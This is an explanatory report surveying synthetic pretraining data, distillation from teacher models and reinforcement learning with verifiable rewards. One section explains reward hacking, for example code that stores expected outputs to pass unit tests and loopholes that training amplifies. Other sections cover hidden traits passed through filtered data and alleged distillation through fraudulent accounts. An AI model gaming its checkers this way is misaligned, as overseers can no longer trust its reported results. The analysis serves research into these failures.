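An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the synthetic text answered more than 4,600 multiple-choice questions about the books without access to them. Its accuracy improved log-linearly with the amount of synthetic text. At 455 million tokens, the improvement was 80% of what the original model gained from consulting the books. The trained model also did better than the original when both could consult the books.

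*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a 300-million-parameter model trained from scratch on 200 million tokens of web text. With repeated passes over the text and well-chosen settings, the model reached a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rewrites of every page reduced this to 3.41. The researchers estimate that reaching that loss without the rewrites would have required 1.48 times as much real text. Further rewrites would probably have reduced the loss only slightly more.

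Arranging the text differently helped more. Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document, with the original at the end, raised the figure to 1.64. The best method, which divided each page into pieces and inserted a model's explanation of how each piece leads to the next, raised it to 1.80. As with EntiGraph, text that explained the connections in a document helped more than further paraphrasing.

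### Where the gains come from

Rewriting removes clutter, presents the same fact in more ways, brings the text closer to the form of test questions, and may add knowledge from the model that does the rewriting. The studies differ in which of these effects they can separate.

| Study | Main measure | Does the comparison use the same source pages? | Outside model that wrote the text |
|---|---|---|---|
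| Kang and colleagues | Loss on human text | Yes | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
| DatologyAI, 7.7 times faster | Benchmarks | No | Not separated from other effects |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Benchmarks | Yes against FineWeb, no against DCLM | Several, 135 million to 27 billion parameters |
| Kim and colleagues | Loss on web text | Yes | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
| Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining | Benchmarks and perplexity | Yes | None, apart from document matching |
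| EntiGraph | Questions about the books | Yes | GPT-4 Turbo |

Cleaner text can account for only part of the gain. Summaries raised DatologyAI's score by 1.2 points over training on the same text again, which supports the idea that models learn more per token from denser text. But Kang and colleagues' rewritten pages beat an unfiltered web archive only as part of a mix. If cleanliness were the main cause, they should also have beaten it by themselves.

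The rewritten text's similarity to the tests explains much of the benchmark results. With text generated by SmolLM2, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, by 18.72 points over DCLM. The table prompt also includes an instruction to write a question and answer about each table. SQuAD is one of 12 equally weighted tests, so that increase alone adds about 1.6 points to the table format's average score. The average gain across all four new formats with SmolLM2 was 2.8 points. On two tests of everyday common sense, the new formats did worse than web text.

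Copied test questions are an unlikely explanation, since the team found fewer overlaps with the tests in the rewritten text than in its source. Practice with the format is more plausible. *RePro* (2025) also supports this explanation. It found that question-and-answer text helped with reading comprehension and factual knowledge but raised the overall score less than rewrites that stayed close to the original, even though a much stronger model had written the questions.

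This may also be why researchers disagree about the best mix, since a model graded on predicting human prose presumably needs more of it in training. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, scores peaked when rewritten text made up 60% to 80% of the total, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend.

Quiz practice can't explain all of the gains, because Kang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found lower loss on ordinary human text. Kim and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they tested on the same kind of web pages they started from and compared rewriting with carefully tuned training on repeated text. The gains most likely come from presenting the same content in more varied ways, and EntiGraph's advantage over paraphrasing supports this.

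The writing model's own knowledge is harder to rule out as a source of the gain. DatologyAI found that the weakest of four writing models on general benchmarks produced the best training text, which suggests that the gain did not come mainly from what the writer knew. But even a small writing model has usually trained on far more text than the roughly 20 billion tokens given to the models in these tests, so it could still add some knowledge. Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining provides the clearest evidence that a gain remains without this added knowledge, although the method's effect on the prediction of web text was small in the longest runs.

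It is also unclear whether larger models benefit more or less. Kang and colleagues' curves suggest that larger models tolerate less synthetic text. But DatologyAI's lead over RedPajama was about the same at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining worked better at 6 billion than at 3 billion. None of the controlled experiments went beyond a trillion tokens, while the runs in which Microsoft AI's initially favoured option fell behind were 20 trillion tokens long.

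## How far can a model get by learning from a stronger one?

A model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions can become much better at mathematics and coding, but it usually remains somewhat weaker than its teacher. When a student has surpassed its teacher, its training has usually involved more than that teacher's answers, such as a checker that removed the wrong ones or additional teachers with different strengths.

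### How distillation works

In the simplest kind of distillation, a developer has the teacher answer a large set of questions, discards the answers that fail a check, and trains the student to predict the others token by token. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the student also trains on the reasoning trace, the long working that comes before the answer. The method needs only the teacher's text, so a developer can use it on a competitor's model through an ordinary customer account.

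A developer that runs the teacher itself can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 95% and "Sydney" 4%. The text contains only one of these words, but the probabilities cover every alternative. Some writers reserve the word distillation for training on these probabilities. The newsletter Ahead of AI describes training on text outputs alone as "not distillation in the traditional sense".

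Developers measure the gap between the two models with a quantity called KL divergence, which has two directions. If P_T(v) and P_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, then

forward KL = Σ P_T(v) × log(P_T(v) / P_S(v))

reverse KL = Σ P_S(v) × log(P_S(v) / P_T(v)).

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes the student for assigning low probability to tokens the teacher is likely to produce. Reverse KL uses the student's own probability as the weight and mainly penalizes the student for producing tokens the teacher would be unlikely to produce.

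A student trained only on its teacher's solutions gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation provides that practice by having the student write the solution and the teacher rate every token of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a form of reinforcement learning in which the teacher supplies the reward. DeepSeek used on-policy distillation, with a reverse KL loss, to combine specialist models into *DeepSeek-V4*.

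### From copied style to copied skill

In 2023, many people believed that imitation could cheaply close the gap with ChatGPT. Stanford researchers had trained a small Llama model on 52,000 examples from GPT-3.5. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* repeats the claim that the model performed comparably to GPT-3.5 and cost less than $600.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether weaker models could match ChatGPT by training on its outputs. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and coding, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse, even with more data. They had learned ChatGPT's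 confident, well-organised style, and raters without expert knowledge missed the errors.

Narrow imitation worked far better than broad imitation. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of one factual test, a model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Larger base models also did steadily better, but adding general conversations to the training data did not help.

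DeepSeek had much better results two years later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company trained six open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model, R1. It did not use reinforcement learning on these six models. For comparison, DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Test (% correct) | Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
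|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model beat the one trained with reinforcement learning alone on every benchmark, but it scored below its teacher, R1, on all of them. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained with reinforcement learning alone may need enormous amounts of compute to match distilled ones. That conclusion looks too strong, because Alibaba soon released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that learned to reason through reinforcement learning and, according to *Compact Reasoning*, beat R1 on some benchmarks. However, Alibaba did not disclose the training data, which may have included a teacher's outputs.

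It is hard to say why R1's students learned so much more than ChatGPT's imitators. The students had stronger base models, far more examples and full reasoning traces, and their examples concentrated on subjects that the tests cover. Results from DeepSeek's smallest student suggest that the older finding still partly holds. With 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 28.9% of AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%. In programming, it scored 16.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with GPT-4o's 32.9%, but earned a higher rating than GPT-4o on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site.

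### Skills pass more easily than facts

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) describes a controlled experiment that separated a teacher model's knowledge from its skills. The knowledge was 25 random tables, each of which gives a digit for every pair of digits. The entries follow no rule, so a model can only memorise them. The skill was combining lookups in the right order when a calculation branches and the model has to hold one result while it works out another.

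All students had already learned 20 of the 25 tables and could carry out simple chains of lookups. One teacher had also learned the other five tables, and another could also do branching calculations. Averaged over four base models, on-policy distillation with reverse KL from the branching teacher raised students' accuracy to 79.1% on branching patterns that neither teacher nor student had trained on, compared with 0.7% when the teacher had no extra skill. Students of the teacher with the extra tables got only 13.1% of single lookups in those tables right, and 0.5% of chains.

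Switching to forward KL restored much of the transfer of facts, probably because reverse KL pushes up a token's score less when the student gives that token a low probability, as it does for facts that are new to it. Suppose ten digits are possible, the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 91%, the student gives it 1%, and both spread the rest evenly. Forward KL then pushes up the student's score for the correct digit about 13 times as hard as reverse KL does. Random tables are a crude stand-in for knowledge, but Tang and Yang found the same pattern on real tests, where reverse KL raised mathematics scores by 6.5 points but did not improve factual recall.

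Even a skill may transfer only partly from teacher to student. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model taught three smaller models to solve mathematics problems with long reasoning. The teacher averaged 85.7% on three tests. The 4-billion-parameter student improved from 53.2% to 65.1%, while the 0.6-billion-parameter student improved only from 23.8% to 29.4%.

The small students often failed because they did not finish. A student would write a correct value early in its working, then continue until it ran out of space. The teacher gave a high probability to stopping where a student had already stopped in a sensible place, but along a typical runaway answer that probability never rose above about one in ten million. Training therefore kept the stops that came after right answers, of which the smallest student had few, and removed most of the others.

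It is less clear whether distillation lets a student solve problems that it previously could not. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that R1's 7-billion-parameter student had a consistently higher pass@k than its base model, which suggests that it had learned new ways of reasoning. In *Solving Without Stopping*, however, at most an eighth of a student's improvement came from problems that it had never solved in 32 or 48 attempts.

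The difference may arise because R1's traces could show its students methods they would never have tried, whereas on-policy feedback covers only what a student writes. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 4-billion-parameter student in the same experiment raised the share of AIME 2026 problems it could solve at least once from 40% to 70%. Tang and Yang also note that Alibaba found on-policy distillation raised Qwen3's pass@64 in mathematics.

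### A stronger teacher can be a worse one

Several experiments have found that a small student can learn more from a weaker teacher than from a stronger one, so the teacher's ability is not the only limit. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned more from the slightly weaker of two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores. The weaker teacher had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and its predictions were closer to the student's own.

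The best teacher also depends on the student's size. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how well each teacher's feedback pointed a student towards correct answers. A 0.6-billion-parameter student got the most useful feedback from a copy of itself that had seen a correct solution. On one of the tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter student got more useful feedback from an 8-billion-parameter teacher than from such a copy.

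*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes checking this directly by showing the student part of a correct solution and counting how often it can finish it. A developer could use this check to choose examples that a particular student can follow. These results provide little evidence about students with tens of billions of parameters, which may be able to follow almost any teacher's reasoning.

### When a student passes its teacher

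Filtering a teacher's answers is the easiest way to improve on the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt. With 64 attempts per problem, the most common answer was correct on 86.7% of problems, and at least one answer was correct on 90.0%. A developer who keeps only the answers that match the most common answer or a known solution has a training set that is more accurate than R1's typical output. A student that learned to reproduce those answers reliably would beat R1's single attempts, but R1's own students were not capable enough to do so.

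In practice, models have got furthest by learning from several teachers. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained separate specialist teachers, mostly by reinforcement learning, then distilled them into one model with 309 billion parameters. The report compares that model with the best teacher on each of 12 tests. The model scored higher on eight and lower on four, and averaged 0.2 points lower overall. It scored 94.1% on AIME 2025, against 93.9% for the best teacher, and 45.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, against 51.7%.

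A model that nearly matches the best specialist in every field is more useful than any one of them, but in these results the student barely exceeds its teachers. By default, Xiaomi also combined the teachers' feedback with rewards for correct answers, so even the small leads may come partly from those rewards. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model that learned from twelve specialists solely by matching their probabilities, without such rewards.

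*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) found a way to aim past the teachers deliberately. It compares each teacher with a reference model, such as the teacher before reinforcement learning, and exaggerates the difference:

P_target ∝ P_ref × (P_T / P_ref)^λ

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary distillation. Suppose a problem has two possible next steps, and reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability of choosing the better one from 20% to 40%. Ordinary distillation would train the student toward 40%, while a λ of 1.25 raises the target to about 46%. In tests on mathematics and code, a student trained this way beat all the specialist models it learned from, which were the same size. The method assumes that the teacher was moving in the right direction but had not gone far enough, which doesn't justify raising λ indefinitely. It has yet to be tested on larger models and a wider range of teachers.

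A student larger than its teacher might also outperform it by drawing on knowledge from its own pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues found that base-model size mattered more than imitation data, which fits this idea. The support is only indirect, though, because none of their students outperformed ChatGPT across all tasks.

Finally, developers can train a student further with reinforcement learning. Xiaomi proposes a cycle in which the distilled model becomes the starting point for new specialists, which then teach the next student. Any gain beyond the original teachers would then come from reinforcement learning and depend on the tasks and checkers it uses, while distillation would pass that gain on to the next student.

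### Training on a competitor's model

Distillation also lets a developer benefit from a rival's spending. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the campaigns broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

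Some of this went beyond copying answers. Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude to grade responses against rubrics, which would make Claude a checker for reinforcement learning, and to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. When a new Claude model came out during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic bases the attribution on its own account records and on partners it does not name. It competes with all three developers, argues for export controls on chips in the same post, and includes no response from them. It claims that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models but does not measure how much any model improved. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for Fortune, placed it in a long-running argument over where normal industry practice becomes fraud. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate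 and says leading developers routinely use it on their own models.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A teacher model can also pass on traits that nobody would notice by reading its text, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they told a model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything besides numbers, then trained a second copy of the model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy often named the same one. A keyword filter like the one NVIDIA used against political bias would not remove any of this data.

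Later work explains part of the effect and narrows the conditions for it. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced it to the numbers that the teacher and student would have predicted differently, and it disappeared when training skipped them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training method. LoRA saves memory by training a small add-on instead of the model's own parameters, and a setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. A Qwen model named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training, compared with 20.8% after training at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters instead.

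The surrounding text mattered just as much. The 50.4% came from tests that opened with the same standard instruction as the training examples, which starts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". Without it, the figure fell to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1.

Their title is slightly broader than what they could test. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Outsiders can train those models only through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not say how the service adjusts them. For open models, a developer can reduce the risk by training all the parameters, or by checking the student's behaviour under the same standard instruction used in training.

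## How does a model learn from its own checked answers, and does it gain new abilities?

A model can learn from its own work if it attempts a problem several times, a checker grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has greatly raised models' scores in mathematics and programming. Much of the gain comes from reliably solving problems that the model could already solve occasionally. Experiments from 2026 suggest that training also enables models to solve some problems for the first time, although they can lose the ability to solve others.

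### Training on the answers that pass

The basic method is older than today's reasoning models. In *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, researchers showed a model a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning on many problems. When its final answer was wrong, they gave it the right one and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. They then trained the model on the reasoning that ended in correct answers and repeated the process.

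A model can learn from its own checked answers only if it gets some right to begin with. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was too weak to do this even with arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses gets half right, so a lot of bad reasoning passed the check and went into the training data.

Rejection sampling is a simpler version without the hints, where the model trains only on the answers that pass the check. DeepSeek used it to make about 600,000 of the 800,000 samples it used to train R1's smaller student models. But the model learns nothing directly from failed answers, and a lucky success on a hard problem counts no more in training than a routine success on an easy one.

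### Comparing attempts with each other

The method in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the failures too. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and the checker gives each one a reward r, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt in proportion to its advantage. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how far one update can move the probabilities and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy.

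The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if a solution contains a mistake that the model later corrects, training makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. Over many attempts this should average out, since mistakes appear more often in solutions that fail.

More generally, if a share p of the group is correct, each correct attempt gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). If only one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets +2.65, but if seven succeed, each gets +0.38. The algorithm therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

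Problems of medium difficulty are therefore the most useful. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared training sets of different difficulty while keeping the number of attempts the same. Medium problems gave the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks in all three model settings. But medium problems become easy as the model improves, so a long training run needs a steady supply of harder ones. Some developers now use models to write them.

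### When a model can check itself

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Anyone can see whether a completed Sudoku grid follows the rules, but filling in the grid takes searching. If a language model is also better at checking than at solving, it could improve by grading its own answers, without an outside checker.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured when this works. Its "generation-verification gap" is the accuracy of the answers a model approves when it grades its own work, minus the accuracy of all its answers. For instance, if a model answers 40% of questions correctly and 55% of the answers it approves are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points, which is roughly how much the model could gain by training on the approved answers. A model that approves right and wrong answers equally often has a gap of zero.

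The team tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and graded every one. On mathematics, the smallest models had almost no gap, or a negative one, even though some of their answers were right. With the more reliable grading methods, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew with pretraining compute.

Models of every size showed almost no gap on factual questions. The largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% of them correctly, and selecting the answers it preferred raised accuracy by less than one point. This is presumably because a model that never learned a fact can't recognise it in an answer.

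The Sudoku results were more surprising. On four-by-four puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved only 8.8%, and filtering its answers added 17 points. Qwen2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer had negligible gains, although the rules are simple. Song and colleagues suggest that models see plenty of checked mathematics during pretraining but very little checked Sudoku. A task can therefore be easy to check in theory but still too hard for a particular model to check.

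The gains also ran out quickly. When Qwen1.5 models graded their own answers to school mathematics problems and trained on the results, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at every size from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied, possibly because the models rejected rare but correct ones. These are old models, and newer ones can probably judge more kinds of answers. But even a better judge would not supply information that the model lacks, whereas an answer key or a unit test supplies some every time it marks an attempt.

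### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and what people supplied

DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration of outside checking in January 2025. It made R1-Zero by training the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it example solutions. During training, the model earned rewards only for a correct result and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

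R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a single attempt, and to 86.7% when it took the most common of several answers. The finished model scored 95.9% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on the LiveCodeBench programming test. During training, its solutions grew much longer, and it rechecked its work and changed approach more often, though DeepSeek had not directly rewarded rechecking or changing approach. Accuracy jumped after 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution, so part of the improvement came from writing longer solutions.

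R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added several more stages of training and example solutions that human annotators had helped to rewrite in a more natural style. R1-Zero's scores were remarkable in early 2025 but are well behind those of current models such as MAI-Thinking-1.

R1-Zero used no human solutions in this stage, but it still depended on people in other ways. Its base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and books written by people, including a good deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may already have picked up some machine-written reasoning. Such reasoning probably wasn't essential, since reinforcement learning also worked for MAI-Thinking-1, and Microsoft AI had tried to keep machine-written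 text out of that model's training data.

People also supplied most of the problems. DeepSeek's collection had 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Software generated some of the logic problems, but the contest problems, exam questions and bug reports originally came from people.

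Checking answers also depended on human work. A mathematics question is useful for this kind of training only if someone has worked out the answer. For one set of contest problems, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to remove faulty tests and incorrect submissions to find the tests that caught mistakes. People now provided problems and ways to check answers instead of writing solutions, so they had to write far less text.

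### A checker for proofs

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of this training because it had no reliable way to grade them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solves this problem by using Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof as inspired by the game-playing program AlphaZero. Lean has the same role in AlphaProof as the rules of the game had in AlphaZero.

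Few mathematical problems are written in Lean, and translating more by hand is very slow. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that DeepMind used a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems, from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions. The general training set contained 80 million formal problems, presumably because one question can have many translations. Some translations were bound to be wrong, but finding a valid proof of a mistranslated statement is still useful practice for the model.

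For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof goes through another round of reinforcement learning before it answers. It trains on the problem and a set of variants, some of which may be easier to prove. This takes a lot of computation for one question, but Lean checks every proof that counts as a success.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11.

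*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* claims that formal checking completely eliminates false reasoning. This is fair for the proof, but Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original question. Somebody has to compare the two, and a small error in translation can make a hard problem trivial. Lean also can't help with a question that nobody has expressed in it. Nature Asia (2025) notes that AlphaProof's developers point to limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

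### How models exploit weak checkers

Most checkers are less strict than Lean. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses will get about two of eight attempts right. The formula then gives the correct guesses the same +1.73 it would give sound reasoning. DeepSeek's 22,000 science questions were multiple-choice, with four to eight options each. Numerical answers are harder to guess, but a solution can still reach the right number through two mistakes that cancel out.

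Unit tests have gaps of another kind, because they cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. If the tests for a sorting function use only three lists, a program can pass by storing the sorted versions and returning the matching one, without being able to sort anything. DeepSeek hid the tests for its contest problems from the model, which makes this trick much harder, but hidden tests can still miss errors.

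Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task, and training can turn a rare hack into a common one. Suppose that one of eight attempts solves a problem properly and another passes by using a loophole. Both get +1.73. If the loophole also works on problems that the model can't solve properly, it will earn rewards more often than proper solutions do, and the model will increasingly use it. A checker that is wrong on one answer in a thousand before training may therefore be wrong far more often by the end.

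Writing and general conversation have no answer key or test suite, so developers usually train another model to grade answers. DeepSeek trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers. Its V3 model compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in quality and balanced the answers' lengths so that the grader would not learn to prefer longer ones.

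Even after these precautions, DeepSeek used the grader's preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because more training on them could lead to reward hacking. It avoided such graders for mathematics, code and logic. For tasks like writing, *DeepSeek-R1* lists dependable rewards as an unsolved problem.

When Song and colleagues used the same grader on answers from larger models, filtering helped less because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the less independent the reward is of the model being trained, the more the measured gains depend on the starting model, the choice of tasks and patterns in the grader that the model can exploit.

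### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

A higher score after reinforcement learning could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now succeeds more consistently on problems it could already solve. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. If training raised the model's success rate per attempt from 1% to 90%, users would see a large improvement, but pass@256 would rise only from 92% to nearly 100%. In practice, researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

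Yue, Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on a single attempt in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version with 128 attempts.

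In a more controlled experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and held back 821 others for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | Held-back problems, pass@1 (%) | Held-back problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
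| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became more than four times as accurate on single attempts at the training problems, while the share it could solve at all fell slightly. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-back problems. Most of the fall in pass@256 on the held-back problems also came in this period, when the model was mainly getting better at questions it had already practised. A larger set of training problems might have prevented some of the loss.

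The same pattern holds for individual problems. The Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. A model trained from it solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of them at least once.

Luck could explain part of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would hit the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64% of problems. To check for this, Yue and colleagues removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the curves kept a similar shape. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model had solved, and found sound reasoning for five of the six they could judge. The programming results are even harder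 to attribute to luck, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

The team concluded that current methods make a model produce good solutions more often but don't teach it new ways of reasoning. It contrasted this with Go, where programs that started from scratch kept discovering new strategies. A language model has far too many possible outputs to explore at random, so it mostly tries those that pretraining has already made likely. The team left open whether much longer training, or tasks with many rounds of interaction, would change the result.

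Even if the team is right, reinforcement learning could still improve models a lot. For all six algorithms it tested, the share of problems the trained model solved in one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the share the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. A method that closed that gap would make the model far more useful without exceeding its supposed limit.

### Evidence that training extends a model's reach

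The total number of problems a model solves can hide gains if the model stops solving some problems as it learns to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) therefore tracked the problems that a base model had failed on all 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, including some from a benchmark outside the training data. As training went on, the model stopped solving a growing number of other problems, which increasingly offset the gains.

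Chance could account for some of the apparent gains. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts in a set. On a second set of 256, it has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once, even with no training in between. Another experiment in the same paper is less open to this objection. It limited the training updates to the hardest group of problems, those with no correct answer in eight attempts, which raised the overall pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's.

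A model can learn from such problems even though it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail 92% of the time, but a later group may well contain a success. Practice on one problem can also make a model better at another. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, in which problems are chosen and ordered to help a model work up to the hard ones.

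*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model can become able to solve problems that were practically out of reach without learning any new kind of step, by getting more accurate at the steps it already knows. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps, and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete all 20 about once in 27,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is about 1%. If practice on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model will solve the long problem on 36% of single attempts.

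This makes part of the dispute a matter of definition. There is a strict theoretical limit, because standard training can't reinforce an answer that the model has no chance of producing. But language models normally give every possible token at least a tiny probability, so this limit rules out very little. In practice, a success has to turn up within the number of attempts a developer can afford to run, and the 20-step example shows how training can change whether it does.

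It is much less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a skill with no basis in pretraining. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds evidence that models learn to combine skills they already had, but leaves open whether they can learn completely new ones. It also cites theoretical work in which reinforcement learning often succeeds only if the base model is already reasonably likely to produce good answers.

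*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* makes the most direct claim that training creates something new inside the model. It identified 13 features (recurring patterns of internal activity) whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. The paper interprets them as reasoning behaviour that training built from scratch. However, the base model may already have had these patterns but rarely used them for reasoning. Even if the patterns are new, they don't by themselves show that the model can solve new problems.

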